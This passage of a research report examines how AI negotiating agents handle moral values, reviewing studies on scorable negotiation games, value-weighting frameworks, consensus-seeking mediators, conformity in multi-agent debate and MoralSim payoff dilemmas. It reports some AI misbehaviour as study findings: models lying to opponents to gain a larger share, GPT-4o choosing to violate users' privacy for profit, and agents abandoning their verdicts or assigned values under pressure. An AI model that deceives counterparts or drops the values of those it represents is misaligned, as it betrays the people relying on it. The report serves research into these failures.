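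The reasons a model writes can also affect the parties, who may read them. A model could immediately rule out selling the burial ground and still write that, on balance, the community's attachment outweighs the company's offer. The community would get the decision it wanted, but reading that the sale had been considered could anger its members, as the hospital administrator's long deliberation angered Tetlock's participants.

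## What do tests of AI negotiators do with values?

Researchers usually test an AI negotiator by giving it a score sheet and counting the points it wins. This lets them compare thousands of negotiations without judging each deal themselves. But if a negotiation involves a moral value, somebody has converted that value into points before the model reads its instructions.

### How a scorable game works

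The format comes from teaching. In 1985 Lawrence Susskind, who described the case of the cubicle poster, recommended "scorable games" as a better way to train negotiators. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, turned one of these role-plays into an early test of language models. In their version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with a government ministry, the city's governor, a workers' union, neighbouring cities and an environmental group called the Green Alliance. A language model plays each of the six parties, and the game has these steps:

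1. The parties must settle five issues, each with three to five options. The government grant, for example, can be £2 billion, £1.5 billion, £1 billion or nothing. A deal takes one option from each issue, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 720 possible deals.
2. Each party receives a secret sheet that gives points to every option. It scores a deal by adding up the points, and its ideal deal scores 100.
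3. Each party also has a minimum score. It may not accept a deal worth less, and it gets the minimum if the talks fail.
4. Eventix proposes its ideal deal. The parties then take 24 turns, in which they support earlier deals or suggest new ones.
5. Eventix makes a final proposal, which passes if at least five parties get their minimum, including Eventix and the ministry.

About 55 of the 720 deals could pass. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached one of these in 81% of games, and the older GPT-3.5 in 20%. When the researchers also told GPT-4 to calculate its score for every recent deal, its success rate fell to 45%. Both models are obsolete, but later tests still score deals in points in much the same way.

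### How seals and whales become points

One issue in the game involves a moral value. The Green Alliance argues that the project might harm local seals and whales. The parties can choose permanent harm within federal guidelines, precautions that preserve the populations, or efforts to enhance the environment. These options are worth 0, 25 and 55 points to the Green Alliance. The location of the buildings is worth up to 45 more, and the other three issues are worth nothing to the group.

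The group's minimum is 50 points. A deal with permanent harm can earn it at most 45, so it always has to refuse one. The minimum works like a constraint here only because so little else on the sheet earns the group points. If the designers had added a donation to a marine reserve worth 10 points, a project that harmed the seals but stayed onshore would score 55. Under its instructions, the group would then prefer that deal to no deal. The other five parties can also pass a deal without the group.

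According to its instruction sheet, the ministry does not want to accept a zone that would significantly harm the environment. The table shows the ministry's scores for three deals in which it gets exactly what it wants on the remaining issues.

| Deal | Grant | Environment | Other issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion grant, permanent harm | 40 | 0 | 35 | 75 |
| £2 billion grant, environment enhanced | 10 | 25 | 35 | 70 |
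| £2 billion grant, populations preserved | 10 | 20 | 35 | 65 |

Saving a billion pounds is worth 30 points to the ministry and the environment at most 25, so the ministry scores highest with the deal that permanently harms the wildlife. An official might read "significant harm" as ruling that deal out, though one could also argue that harm within federal guidelines is not significant. A model that refused the deal would get the minimum of 65 points instead of 75.

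Every party's instructions include the words "you quantify the issues and their corresponding options with scores". GPT-4 mostly complied. As the Green Alliance, it almost never voted for weak environmental protection, but it did so more often as Eventix, which earns points for weak protection. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model follows its assigned payoffs rather than preferences it picked up in training.

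### What the larger tests measured

In a competition run by researchers at MIT, contestants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent negotiated with every other. An early version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan puts the final number at more than 180,000. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than models.

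The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The organisers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how many turns they took, and what impression the agent left on its counterpart. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and so earned more points in the lease and job scenarios. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more.

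The counterpart's impression of the agent is the measure closest to what went wrong when researchers added money to peace deals. An agent that offered to buy a burial ground would presumably make a terrible impression. But Vaccaro and colleagues mention no term in their scenarios that a party would refuse to trade at any price, so the agents had no reason to make such an offer. They could walk away, but only from a bad deal over ordinary interests.

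Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, compared models with students on a business-school negotiation course. They subtract what each party could get without a deal, b, from what the deal gives it, u. The sum of these gains is the "total pie", and a party's share is its own gain divided by that sum:

shareᵢ = (uᵢ − bᵢ) / Σ(uⱼ − bⱼ)

Suppose a job is worth 70 points to a candidate who could get 50 elsewhere, and hiring her is worth 90 to a recruiter whose next choice is worth 60. Their gains are 20 and 30, so the total pie is 50 and the candidate's share is 40%.

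| Scenario | Measure | Students | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting job, six issues | Total pie (normalised) | 0.874 | 0.960 |
| Sale of a property, price only | Share of the pie | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Marketing job, seven issues | Share of the pie | 53.8% | 46.2% |

In the consulting scenario, students negotiated with other students and GPT-5 negotiated with a copy of itself. In the marketing and property scenarios, students negotiated directly with GPT-5. GPT-5 did better than the students in consulting and property and matched them in marketing, where their lead was not statistically significant. Some of the gap in the property scenario may come from the roles, because the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer.

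Zhu and colleagues still let a party refuse a deal outright, by assigning it a utility of minus infinity, which no payment can offset. This works as a constraint, so it has the same drawback when every plan disturbs some graves.

Zhu and colleagues also screened the models with a case in which no deal could satisfy both sides, and kept only those that reliably walked away. Of the five scenarios in the main comparisons, two concern job offers, and the others concern the price of a property, the price of clearing storm debris and a licence for a health compound. As the paper describes them, the scenarios include practical limits, such as a cap on a signing bonus, but no moral value that either side refuses to trade.

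Morality enters PieArena through the negotiators' honesty, while the bargaining itself is over salaries and prices. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40% and Grok 4 about 11%, and models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring assumes people can express their preferences as points and add them up, and that this may fail for taboo trade-offs such as money against safety. They also suggest that people who have trouble specifying their utilities may do so "perhaps incorrectly and to their own detriment". This is close to the economists' view that such trade-offs are unavoidable.

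These scenarios are typical of the field, according to *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026). The paper surveys earlier work and reports that automated negotiation has dealt mainly with prices, resources and financial gains, using techniques that assume "well-defined, commensurable preferences". Even when researchers studied privacy, they had users exchange personal data for money. This is a position paper arguing for negotiation over ethics, so its survey is not a systematic count, but the MIT competition and PieArena both fit its description.

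Autili and colleagues propose that systems negotiate over ethical preferences within limits set by law and safety rules. Those limits would protect the burial ground only if the law already did. Otherwise, the community's refusal to accept the mine would be one more preference to negotiate.

### Turning cultures into utilities

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, built agents that negotiate over values. They trained a language model on answers to the World Values Survey to represent eight countries, including Iraq, Denmark and the United States. They also assembled 457 contentious questions from international surveys, screening for topics involving "non-negotiable core values (not mere preferences)". One example in their screening instructions is whether the law should oblige adult children to support their elderly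 parents.

Each agent starts with a few principles and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In every round, a program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of weightings from which neither side could gain by departing alone. Each agent then writes new principles in response to the other's position and adds the best one to its list if it brings enough extra utility. The talks end when neither side adds anything. The utility of a principle is a weighted sum:

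U = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is the principle's similarity to the culture's original one, and acceptance is its average similarity to the other side's current principles. Novelty is 1 minus its similarity to the closest of the agent's earlier principles. A program measures similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

Suppose the community's agent can repeat that nobody may dig up the dead, or propose that the company may move them with proper rites. Repeating the ban scores 1 for consistency, say 0.3 for acceptance, and 0 for novelty, for a utility of 6.5. If the new proposal scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 on the same measures, its utility is 7.6. The agent chooses the new proposal because the gains in acceptance and novelty outweigh the loss of consistency with its own culture.

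The formula is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the method, since Zhang and colleagues write that core principles should be "largely non-negotiable". The agents' instructions also rank a culture's own values above the other side's acceptance, much like lexical priority, but the formula gives the two equal weight. The instructions may stop an agent from writing a principle that betrays its culture's values, but if it writes one anyway, the formula can still select it.

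The agents' moral language also starts as numbers. Language models often misread raw weights, so a set of rules converts them into phrases. In one example, a weight of 0.45 becomes "We highly value the protection of traditional cultural heritage", and a weight of 0.10 on cultural innovation becomes "marginal consideration". In the transcript, such phrasing would look like a statement of conviction.

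Zhang and colleagues compared their method with debate and with "consultancy", in which each agent revises its answer with the other culture in mind. Across seven pairs of countries, their method scored 83.88% on acceptance, against 41.00% for debate and 38.87% for consultancy. Under their method, agents also kept 56.43% of their original stances on ten basic values, compared with about 50% under the other two.

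The acceptance score is based on how surprising each agent finds the other's statement. A topic counts as a success if the gap between the two agents' surprise scores narrows, and no one is asked whether they accept the outcome. If the scores begin at 10 and 30 and end at 40 and 45, the gap shrinks from 20 to 5, so the topic counts as a success even though both agents now find the other's position more surprising.

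The other score is easier to interpret but less favorable. The agents kept 56% of their stances, so on average they changed their position on more than four of the ten values. The score also counts all ten values equally, so it doesn't show whether an agent gave way on the value its culture cared about most. In one negotiation, an agent for English-speaking culture and one for African-Islamic culture settled on respect for sovereignty, with weights of 0.62 and 0.61. Human rights became secondary, which someone who holds them sacred might consider a defeat.

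### Who chose the weights?

People set the point values in each of these tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues made the environment worth 25 points to the ministry, and Zhang and colleagues chose the ratio of 5 to 5 to 2. A model that trades by these points is following its instructions, so a high score doesn't show that it turns values into quantities by habit. A low score may reflect poor arithmetic rather than moral scruple. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' game, 19% of GPT-3.5's proposals fell below its own minimum, largely because it miscalculated.

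Good results in these tests are also weak evidence of how a model would handle a dispute over values. Some of the skills may carry over, since working out what the other side cares about would help in a mixed dispute like the one over the poster. But when the sheet gives every option a finite score, the test cannot show whether the model would recognise a refusal that no offer could change.

The system around the model can still turn values into quantities. A firm that deploys a negotiator has to tell it what the client wants, and a score sheet is a convenient way to do that. If the firm asks the community to rate its burial ground from 0 to 100, it has reduced the burial ground's value to a number before the model receives the case, and a better model would only carry out the trade more skilfully.

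## What goes wrong when AI agents negotiate over beliefs and values?

The claim that negotiating bots oversimplify moral reasoning comes from Chen's master's thesis in technology and policy, written under Lawrence Susskind. Chen took data from a repository of prompts for simulated negotiations, counted the outcomes of two-party talks, and assessed Kantian values such as transparency and consent. Chen also found that the bots tended to obscure cultural considerations.

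The thesis's abstract gives no figures or examples for these failures, so it doesn't show how often they happened or what a bot did when it oversimplified. The bot might have offered money in exchange for a sacred value, split the difference on a question of fact, or proposed wording that both sides could sign but neither believed. These mistakes have different causes, and researchers have studied some much more closely than others.

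### Prices for values and averages for facts

An agent that is good at logrolling looks for something the other side wants more than what that side would give up. If the community refuses the mine, such an agent may conclude that the offer was too low and raise it. The same move angered moral absolutists in the Israeli-Palestinian surveys. This failure is plausible, but we can't learn how often it happens from Chen's abstract or from the points-based games, whose designers either assigned points to the moral values or left them out.

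Splitting the difference could also cause trouble when the two sides disagree about facts. Suppose the company's engineers believe the wells are safe if each blast uses no more than 100 kilograms of explosive, while the community's engineers put the limit at 20. An agent that treats this like any other issue might propose 60. That looks fair because each side moves by 40 kilograms, but if the community's engineers are right, the blasting will still foul the wells.

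If two experts make honest, independent errors, the average of their estimates is often closer to the truth than either one. But parties to a negotiation choose what to claim. A company that expects the agent to split the difference can claim that 180 kilograms is safe, which moves the midpoint to 100. The points-based games don't test for this failure either, because players earn points for the terms of a deal, not for making true claims about the wells.

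### Statements that everyone can sign

A mediator can also appear to settle a dispute by proposing wording that each side interprets differently. For example, the community might take "The company will treat the burial ground with respect" to mean no digging, while the company takes it to mean careful digging.

The best-known system for writing shared statements is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

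1. The members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, and the system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member.
4. A voting rule combines the rankings and picks a winner, as if the members had held an election.
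5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

A predecessor of the system chose statements using the predicted strength of each person's agreement, for example by giving everyone's preferences equal weight and picking the statement with the highest total. This assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be compared directly with another's, which Tessler and colleagues call questionable. The method may also reward people who exaggerate.

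Rankings avoid that common scale, but they don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose five villagers must choose between a ban on digging and a plan to move the graves with proper rites. Three of them mildly prefer the rites, rating the ban 5 and the rites 6. The other two hold the ground sacred and rate the ban 10 and the rites 0. The ban wins on total ratings, 35 to 18. If only the rankings count, the rites win by three votes to two, because a ranking shows only that the other two villagers placed digging second, not that they could never accept it.

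Tessler and colleagues report that the machine at first represented majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but gave minorities more than their share after the critiques. Its statements also won more endorsement than those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred them. Groups were less divided after the process, which suggests that some people had changed their minds and not just approved a convenient wording. However, people can change their minds about the voting age more easily than they can give up a sacred value.

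Critics have mostly objected to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that a system optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, since he did not think people should structure their discussions to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the optimisation target, the training data and the method of combining opinions each contain a view about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also place the machine in a wider pattern of technical fixes that take the politics out of political problems.

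According to a sample description in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If everyone in the group is wrong about the wells, they may all endorse a statement that repeats the error.

Later work has tried to reduce the effort the process demands. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that people's attention is now the bottleneck, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion evolves. It explores AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would save time, but a representative might endorse a statement that the person it represents would have refused, and that person would find out only afterwards.

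### Rewarding agents for reaching agreement

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model without people by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. They generated 1,100 dilemmas, ranging from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. They also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that always wants the cheapest option and one that wants to invest in the best.

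Two copies of Qwen3-14B each took one persona and talked for up to seven turns. After every turn, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, the copy being trained wrote a summary of the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If the talks failed, the reward was 0.

The training method compares eight dialogues about the same dilemma. Each dialogue's advantage is its reward r minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

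advantage = (r − average) / standard deviation

Suppose seven dialogues end in plans worth 4 points and one ends without agreement and scores 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32, so each successful dialogue has an advantage of about +0.38 and the failed one about −2.65. Training then makes the words of the failed dialogue much less likely.

A negotiation that ends without agreement earns zero reward, whatever the cause. The agreement judge must answer "NO" if the two sides are still debating, have postponed the decision or have agreed to disagree. If the community's agent refuses to the end because it holds that nobody may dig up the dead, it gets the same zero as an agent that rambles. It can reject a particular proposal and still earn a reward if the company later agrees to a plan that leaves the graves alone. If the company never agrees to such a plan, the agent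 gets no reward for refusing, even when the refusal is justified.

To guard against some false agreements, the judge must also answer "NO" if one side gives in unwillingly, or if the two sides agree on vague principles without specific actions. For example, it should answer "NO" to "Treat the burial ground with respect."

The agreement rate on new dilemmas was already about 91% before the model was rewarded for agreeing, and it rose to 97% after training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also compared the negotiation-trained model with the original and with a version they had trained for Collective Agency without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged which of two models had resolved a conflict better, and the researchers discarded its verdict if it changed when they swapped the order of the answers. The table gives the results with some randomness in the models' word choice.

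| Comparison | Conflicts the first model resolved better | Average rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiating, against the original | 63.0% | 1.64 against 2.07 |
| Trained without negotiating, against the original | 41.8% | 1.67 against 2.07 |
| Trained by negotiating, against trained without | 72.8% | 1.64 against 1.67 |

Both trained versions of the model agreed sooner than the original, but the one trained without negotiating produced worse resolutions. Fast agreement is therefore a poor sign that a resolution is good, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect premature compromise.

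In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent's goal is to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other's is to get justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends that the therapist guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. According to the model, this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated" and compromises neither professional ethics nor justice.

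Encouraging a confession is probably what a good therapist would try first, and GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's plan for an anonymous disclosure. But the plan the agents agreed on resolves the conflict only if the client agrees to confess. If the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between the same two values.

The scoring instructions may encourage this by having GPT-4o-mini reward synthesis, in which everyone gains, over compromise, in which everyone loses a little. A summary that reports an unavoidable loss would probably score lower than one that reports no loss, even though a tragic trade-off always involves one.

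These results are also less reliable than the win rates suggest. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the dialogues, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini in only 28, and the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.24. No humans judged the outcomes. Most of the 25 training pairs describe working styles rather than moral convictions. The pair with the lowest agreement rate, 82.5%, set a perfectly orderly plan against one with an element of chaos.

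### The order of speaking

Agents can also converge because of when they speak. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate the 1,000 dilemmas that most divided users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the writer, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

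In the simultaneous format, two models gave their verdicts and reasons independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and answered again, for up to four rounds. The models were instructed to make the correct verdict their first priority and not to change their minds merely to reach consensus. The table shows the results as shares of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Agreed in the first round | Changed its first verdict |
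|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT and Gemini initially disagreed in 464 debates. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of these (89%), while GPT changed its verdict in six. If arguments alone decided the outcome, GPT's would have to be better than Gemini's almost every time.

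The turn-taking format, in which the second model read the first model's answer before giving its own, makes that explanation harder to believe. When Claude went first, GPT immediately agreed with it in nearly 90% of debates, although the two had agreed in only 66% when they answered independently. In the simultaneous format, GPT almost never gave way to Claude. GPT could read Claude's reasons in both formats, but in the simultaneous one it had already given its own verdict before reading them.

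When GPT went first and Claude second, only about 40% of debates ended in the first round. Gemini behaved more like GPT and agreed in about 90% of cases when it answered second. When all three models took turns, they reached consensus on almost every dilemma.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate each AI model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to adopt the others' verdicts. GPT's odds of giving a verdict were 8.31 times as high if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, compared with 4.39 times for Claude and 2.76 times for Gemini. GPT's odds also rose by a factor of 9.20 for each other model that had already given that verdict in the current round. The factor was 5.21 for Gemini, while Claude's factor of 1.03 meant almost no effect. If GPT would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), one other model choosing it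 first raises the odds to 0.25 × 9.20 = 2.3, a probability of about 70%.

The models might still have been persuaded in some debates, so the researchers also compared the values in the models' explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or conflict resolution. The similarity of two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, have a similarity of 3/7, or about 0.43.

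When models agreed on a verdict, the similarity of their values was roughly 0.4 to 0.5. This is nearly as high as the method allows, since Gemini's labels and a person's labels for the same explanations had a similarity of only 0.53. In simultaneous debates that began in disagreement, similarity rose by 30% to 60% when the models reached consensus and by 6% to 17% when they didn't.

This could mean that the models came to share values and therefore agreed, or that a model which had switched sides borrowed the other's reasons to justify the switch. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT's language of personal liberty after changing their verdicts, which fits either explanation. When told to emphasise empathy, the models mentioned it 20% to 40% more, but the course of the debates hardly changed. This favours the second explanation, because it suggests that at least some of the values models cite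 have little to do with how a debate goes.

At least one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rarely changed its verdict and showed no tendency to copy earlier speakers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, newer models have replaced the ones they tested, and the debates were about assigning blame, not making a deal. Still, anyone who sets up talks between agents has to decide who speaks first. If the company's agent speaks first and proposes moving the graves, and the community's agent is as likely to copy earlier speakers as GPT-4.1 was, the community could lose its burial ground because of the speaking order.

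### When doing right costs money

Numbers may crowd out moral considerations even if nobody tells an agent to maximise them. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested this with a simulation called MoralSim. In one scenario, the model is John, who runs a company that develops a language model and competes with Kate's. Each month, John decides whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If 100 new users are available, the companies' profits are:

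| | Kate respects privacy | Kate violates privacy |
|---|---|---|
| John respects privacy | John 50, Kate 50 | John 25, Kate 75 |
| John violates privacy | John 75, Kate 25 | John 30, Kate 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. John earns more by violating privacy whatever Kate does, but both earn less if both violate it than if neither does. Backmann and colleagues also used a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally. With two players and a pot that grows by half, each pound returns 75 pence to the player who paid it in, so each earns more by letting the other pay.

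They set both games in three moral contexts: protecting privacy, honouring a contract to report earnings truthfully, and avoiding pollution. A neutral version had the same kind of payoffs but no moral story. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected. The morality score is the share of rounds in which a model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of its money it contributed.

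| Model | Neutral version | Moral contexts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The moral context raised cooperation in every model, so the payoffs did not entirely override morality. But no model scored 100%, as it would have if it had treated the moral rule as a constraint. The prompts gave the agents no explicit goal, unlike the points-based games, where models were instructed to collect points. Yet in one published answer GPT-4o made the payoffs its goal, choosing to violate privacy "to maximize potential profit".

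A middling score may reflect fairness more than greed. An agent that copied its opponent's last move would score around 50%, because half of its opponents always cooperated and half always defected. In the moral contexts, Claude's moves matched its opponent's previous move 76.1% of the time, compared with an expected 50% for an agent that always made the same move. Refusing to share earnings with a partner who cheats is arguably reasonable. Violating users' privacy because a competitor does is harder to defend, since the users have done nothing wrong, but both choices count the same in the score.

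MoralSim also can't show that the numbers caused the bad behaviour, because Backmann and colleagues varied the moral story and kept the payoffs. Testing the effect of numbers would require keeping the story and replacing the payoffs with words. Samway and colleagues came closer with their car dilemmas, which varied the size of the groups. The agents in MoralSim also could not talk to each other, so unlike negotiators, they could not make promises or hear objections.

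### Whose values last through a conversation

An agent that negotiates for someone else must represent that person's values throughout the talks. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested how long models hold to the values they are given in *Model vs. User* (2026). They used ten scenarios based on two conflicts from Schwartz's theory of basic human values. One is between self-direction and security, as when personal autonomy clashes with social expectations. The other is between universalism (concern for others' interests) and power (the pursuit of one's own interests).

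Three assistant models (Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) each talked for ten turns with a simulated user, played by a fourth model. The researchers steered the assistant towards one value, while the user pushed towards the same value or the opposite one. Two of the four steering methods used written instructions, either given once or repeated when the assistant drifted. The other two altered the assistant's internal activations, with a fixed or an adjustable strength.

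To measure the effect, they trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to estimate from a model's activations how strongly each value is present. Alignment at turn t is the difference between the standardised scores of the two values:

Aₜ = zₐ − z_b

Without steering, all three models leaned towards self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to move towards it. When the assistant was steered towards one value and the user pushed for the opposing one, the average alignment stayed on the side the model already favoured in 39 of 48 cases. Whether the assistant or the user was on that side made little difference.

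Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias usually determines who prevails. This is slightly overstated, because the models started on the favoured side of zero, so a push in the other direction could have moved a model a long way without taking it past zero.

The changes over time are more worrying for a negotiator. In the conflict between universalism and power, the researchers instructed the smaller Llama to favour power while the user also argued for power. It moved towards power for the first few turns, then drifted back and favoured universalism by turn seven. Steering a model by altering its activations produced less drift but could make its replies incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen towards security with a fixed strength and the user agreed, Qwen fell into repetition and its coherence averaged 25.0 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering.

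The measurements are rough. Given one text that expresses a value and one that does not, the probes would score the first higher about 83% of the time, and nobody checked them against human judgements of these conversations. Subtracting one value's score from the other's also reduces the conflict to a single number, which can be the same for a reply that takes both values seriously and a reply that ignores both. Real users may also push harder than a simulated one, or argue less consistently.

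Even so, this kind of drift could be one way an agent obscures cultural considerations, as Chen put it. A community that guards its ancestors' graves may care more about tradition and security than about individual choice. Its agent could state that position faithfully at first, then several turns later describe the graves as a matter for each family to decide. The sentences would still be fluent, and a villager who read only the opening statement would have no reason to suspect a change.

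## How can reduction to weights be detected?

If an agent sells the burial ground for $80 million, it may have worked out a price for it or favoured whichever option was listed first. If it refuses, it may be following a rule or holding out for $90 million. A single negotiation can't show which explanation is right, so a researcher has to repeat it many times, changing one thing at a time.

Some of the tests below come from published studies that asked models standalone questions and did not have them negotiate. The price sweep, the small-improvement probe and the transcript coding scheme were designed for this report, and their examples use invented numbers.

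### Which changes should make a difference?

In the journal *Nature*, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities propose a general approach that separates moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that advises the community to keep its graves performs well, but it might do so only because it tends to side with villagers against mining companies.

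Familiar dilemmas are poor tests of competence because models have learned from texts that contain both the dilemmas and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, written so that a model can't guess what answer the questioner hopes for. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to ask the same question in several wordings and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question when the format changed between multiple choice and a brief open-ended reply.

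They also propose swapping details in and out of a scenario and checking that only the relevant ones change the answer. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

This idea applies well to negotiation. The size of a payment should be irrelevant to a community that holds its burial ground sacred, but it should matter a great deal to one that wants to sell a forest. An agent that reduces values to weights will respond to the payment in both cases.

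Competence in this sense does not have to mean weighing, although Wasson and colleagues count the ability to weigh the values at stake as one part of it. The *MOREBENCH* rubrics similarly gave credit for weighing.

### Swapping the order and changing the words

Before running any other test, researchers need to check that a model's answers depend on its values rather than on the layout of the question. If the answers depend on the layout, a fitted weight describes the layout and can't support any claim about the model's values.

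Suppose a model must choose between sparing the graves and sparing the wells. It picks the graves 90% of the time when they come first and 30% of the time when they come second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for the graves. But position moves the model's answers 30 percentage points either side of that average, three times the 10 points by which the average exceeds an even split. Another model might pick the graves 65% of the time when they come first and 55% when they come second. Position moves its answers by only 5 points either way, but its average is also 60%, so a researcher who published only averages would report the same value for both models.

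Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of two wrongs usually changed a model's ranking. In 5 of their 30 comparisons, the order alone changed whether the answers could come from a mixture of rankings. They argue that researchers should establish that a model's choices have a structure before asking whether its values match people's.

Wording can matter as much as order. MINT Lab describes a study by Yuan and colleagues that gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The most advanced models were consistent only 60% to 80% of the time across different wordings of the same dilemma. With two possible answers, coin flips would match half the time, so 60% agreement between two wordings would be close to chance. In other respects, the models seemed to follow a firm rule. They chose truth over loyalty 93.48% of the time, and their preferences held even when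 the researchers spelled out bad consequences.

If the model's answers change with the position or the phrasing, they aren't evidence of its values, even if the pattern is regular. If the answers stay the same, the model may have weights or a fixed rule, and the researcher needs another test to tell which.

Rewording can mislead when it changes the meaning. "Relocate the remains" and "dig up the dead" describe the same act, but a villager might accept the first and walk out over the second. Tetlock's work suggests that such descriptions affect what people will tolerate. Several readers, preferably including people who hold the value, should confirm that two wordings are equivalent before anyone counts a changed answer as an error.

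With negotiating agents, a researcher can also change the order of the issues in the brief and the order in which the parties speak. Researchers have already varied the speaking order in debates between models about who was to blame in everyday conflicts, and it often affected the verdict, though those agents were not trying to reach a deal.

### Raising the price

A price sweep tests whether more money makes an agent more willing to give up a sacred value. The agent represents a community, and its brief explains that nobody may disturb the dead in the community's burial ground. A company offers an amount between $1 million and $1 billion for the ground, and the researcher records whether the agent accepts. Each offer starts a new conversation, because an agent that hears ten rising offers in a row might give in to the repetition rather than the money.

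The control is an ordinary asset, such as a commercial forest that the community owns and is willing to sell. Without it, a refusal is hard to interpret. An agent might turn down a billion dollars because the offer looks like fraud, but then it should also turn down a billion for the forest.

If the agent uses weights, a simple curve can describe how often it accepts an offer of m million dollars:

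P(accept) = 1 / (1 + (h/m)ᵏ)

h is the offer the model accepts half the time, and k determines how sharply acceptance rises around that point. The table uses k = 2, with h = 12 for the forest and h = 90 for the burial ground under weights. The last two columns show what a fixed rule and noise might produce. All the figures are invented percentages of 100 conversations.

| Offer | Forest | Burial ground: weights | Burial ground: fixed rule | Burial ground: noise |
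|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| $10 million | 41 | 1 | 0 | 52 |
| $100 million | 99 | 55 | 0 | 47 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 99 | 0 | 51 |

If the agent uses weights, the two curves have the same shape, but the burial ground's curve is further to the right. The agent treats the ground as worth 90/12, or 7.5, forests. If the agent follows a fixed rule against selling the burial ground, that curve stays flat at zero while the agent still sells the forest. If its answers are noise, the curve goes up and down with no upward trend. The curve could also fall as the offer grows, which would resemble the reaction of the moral absolutists in the Israeli-Palestinian surveys.

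An agent whose acceptance rate stays flat at zero might still sell occasionally, or it might have a price above a billion. If it accepted 3% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no acceptances in 100 conversations (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a hundred refusals rule out only frequent sales.

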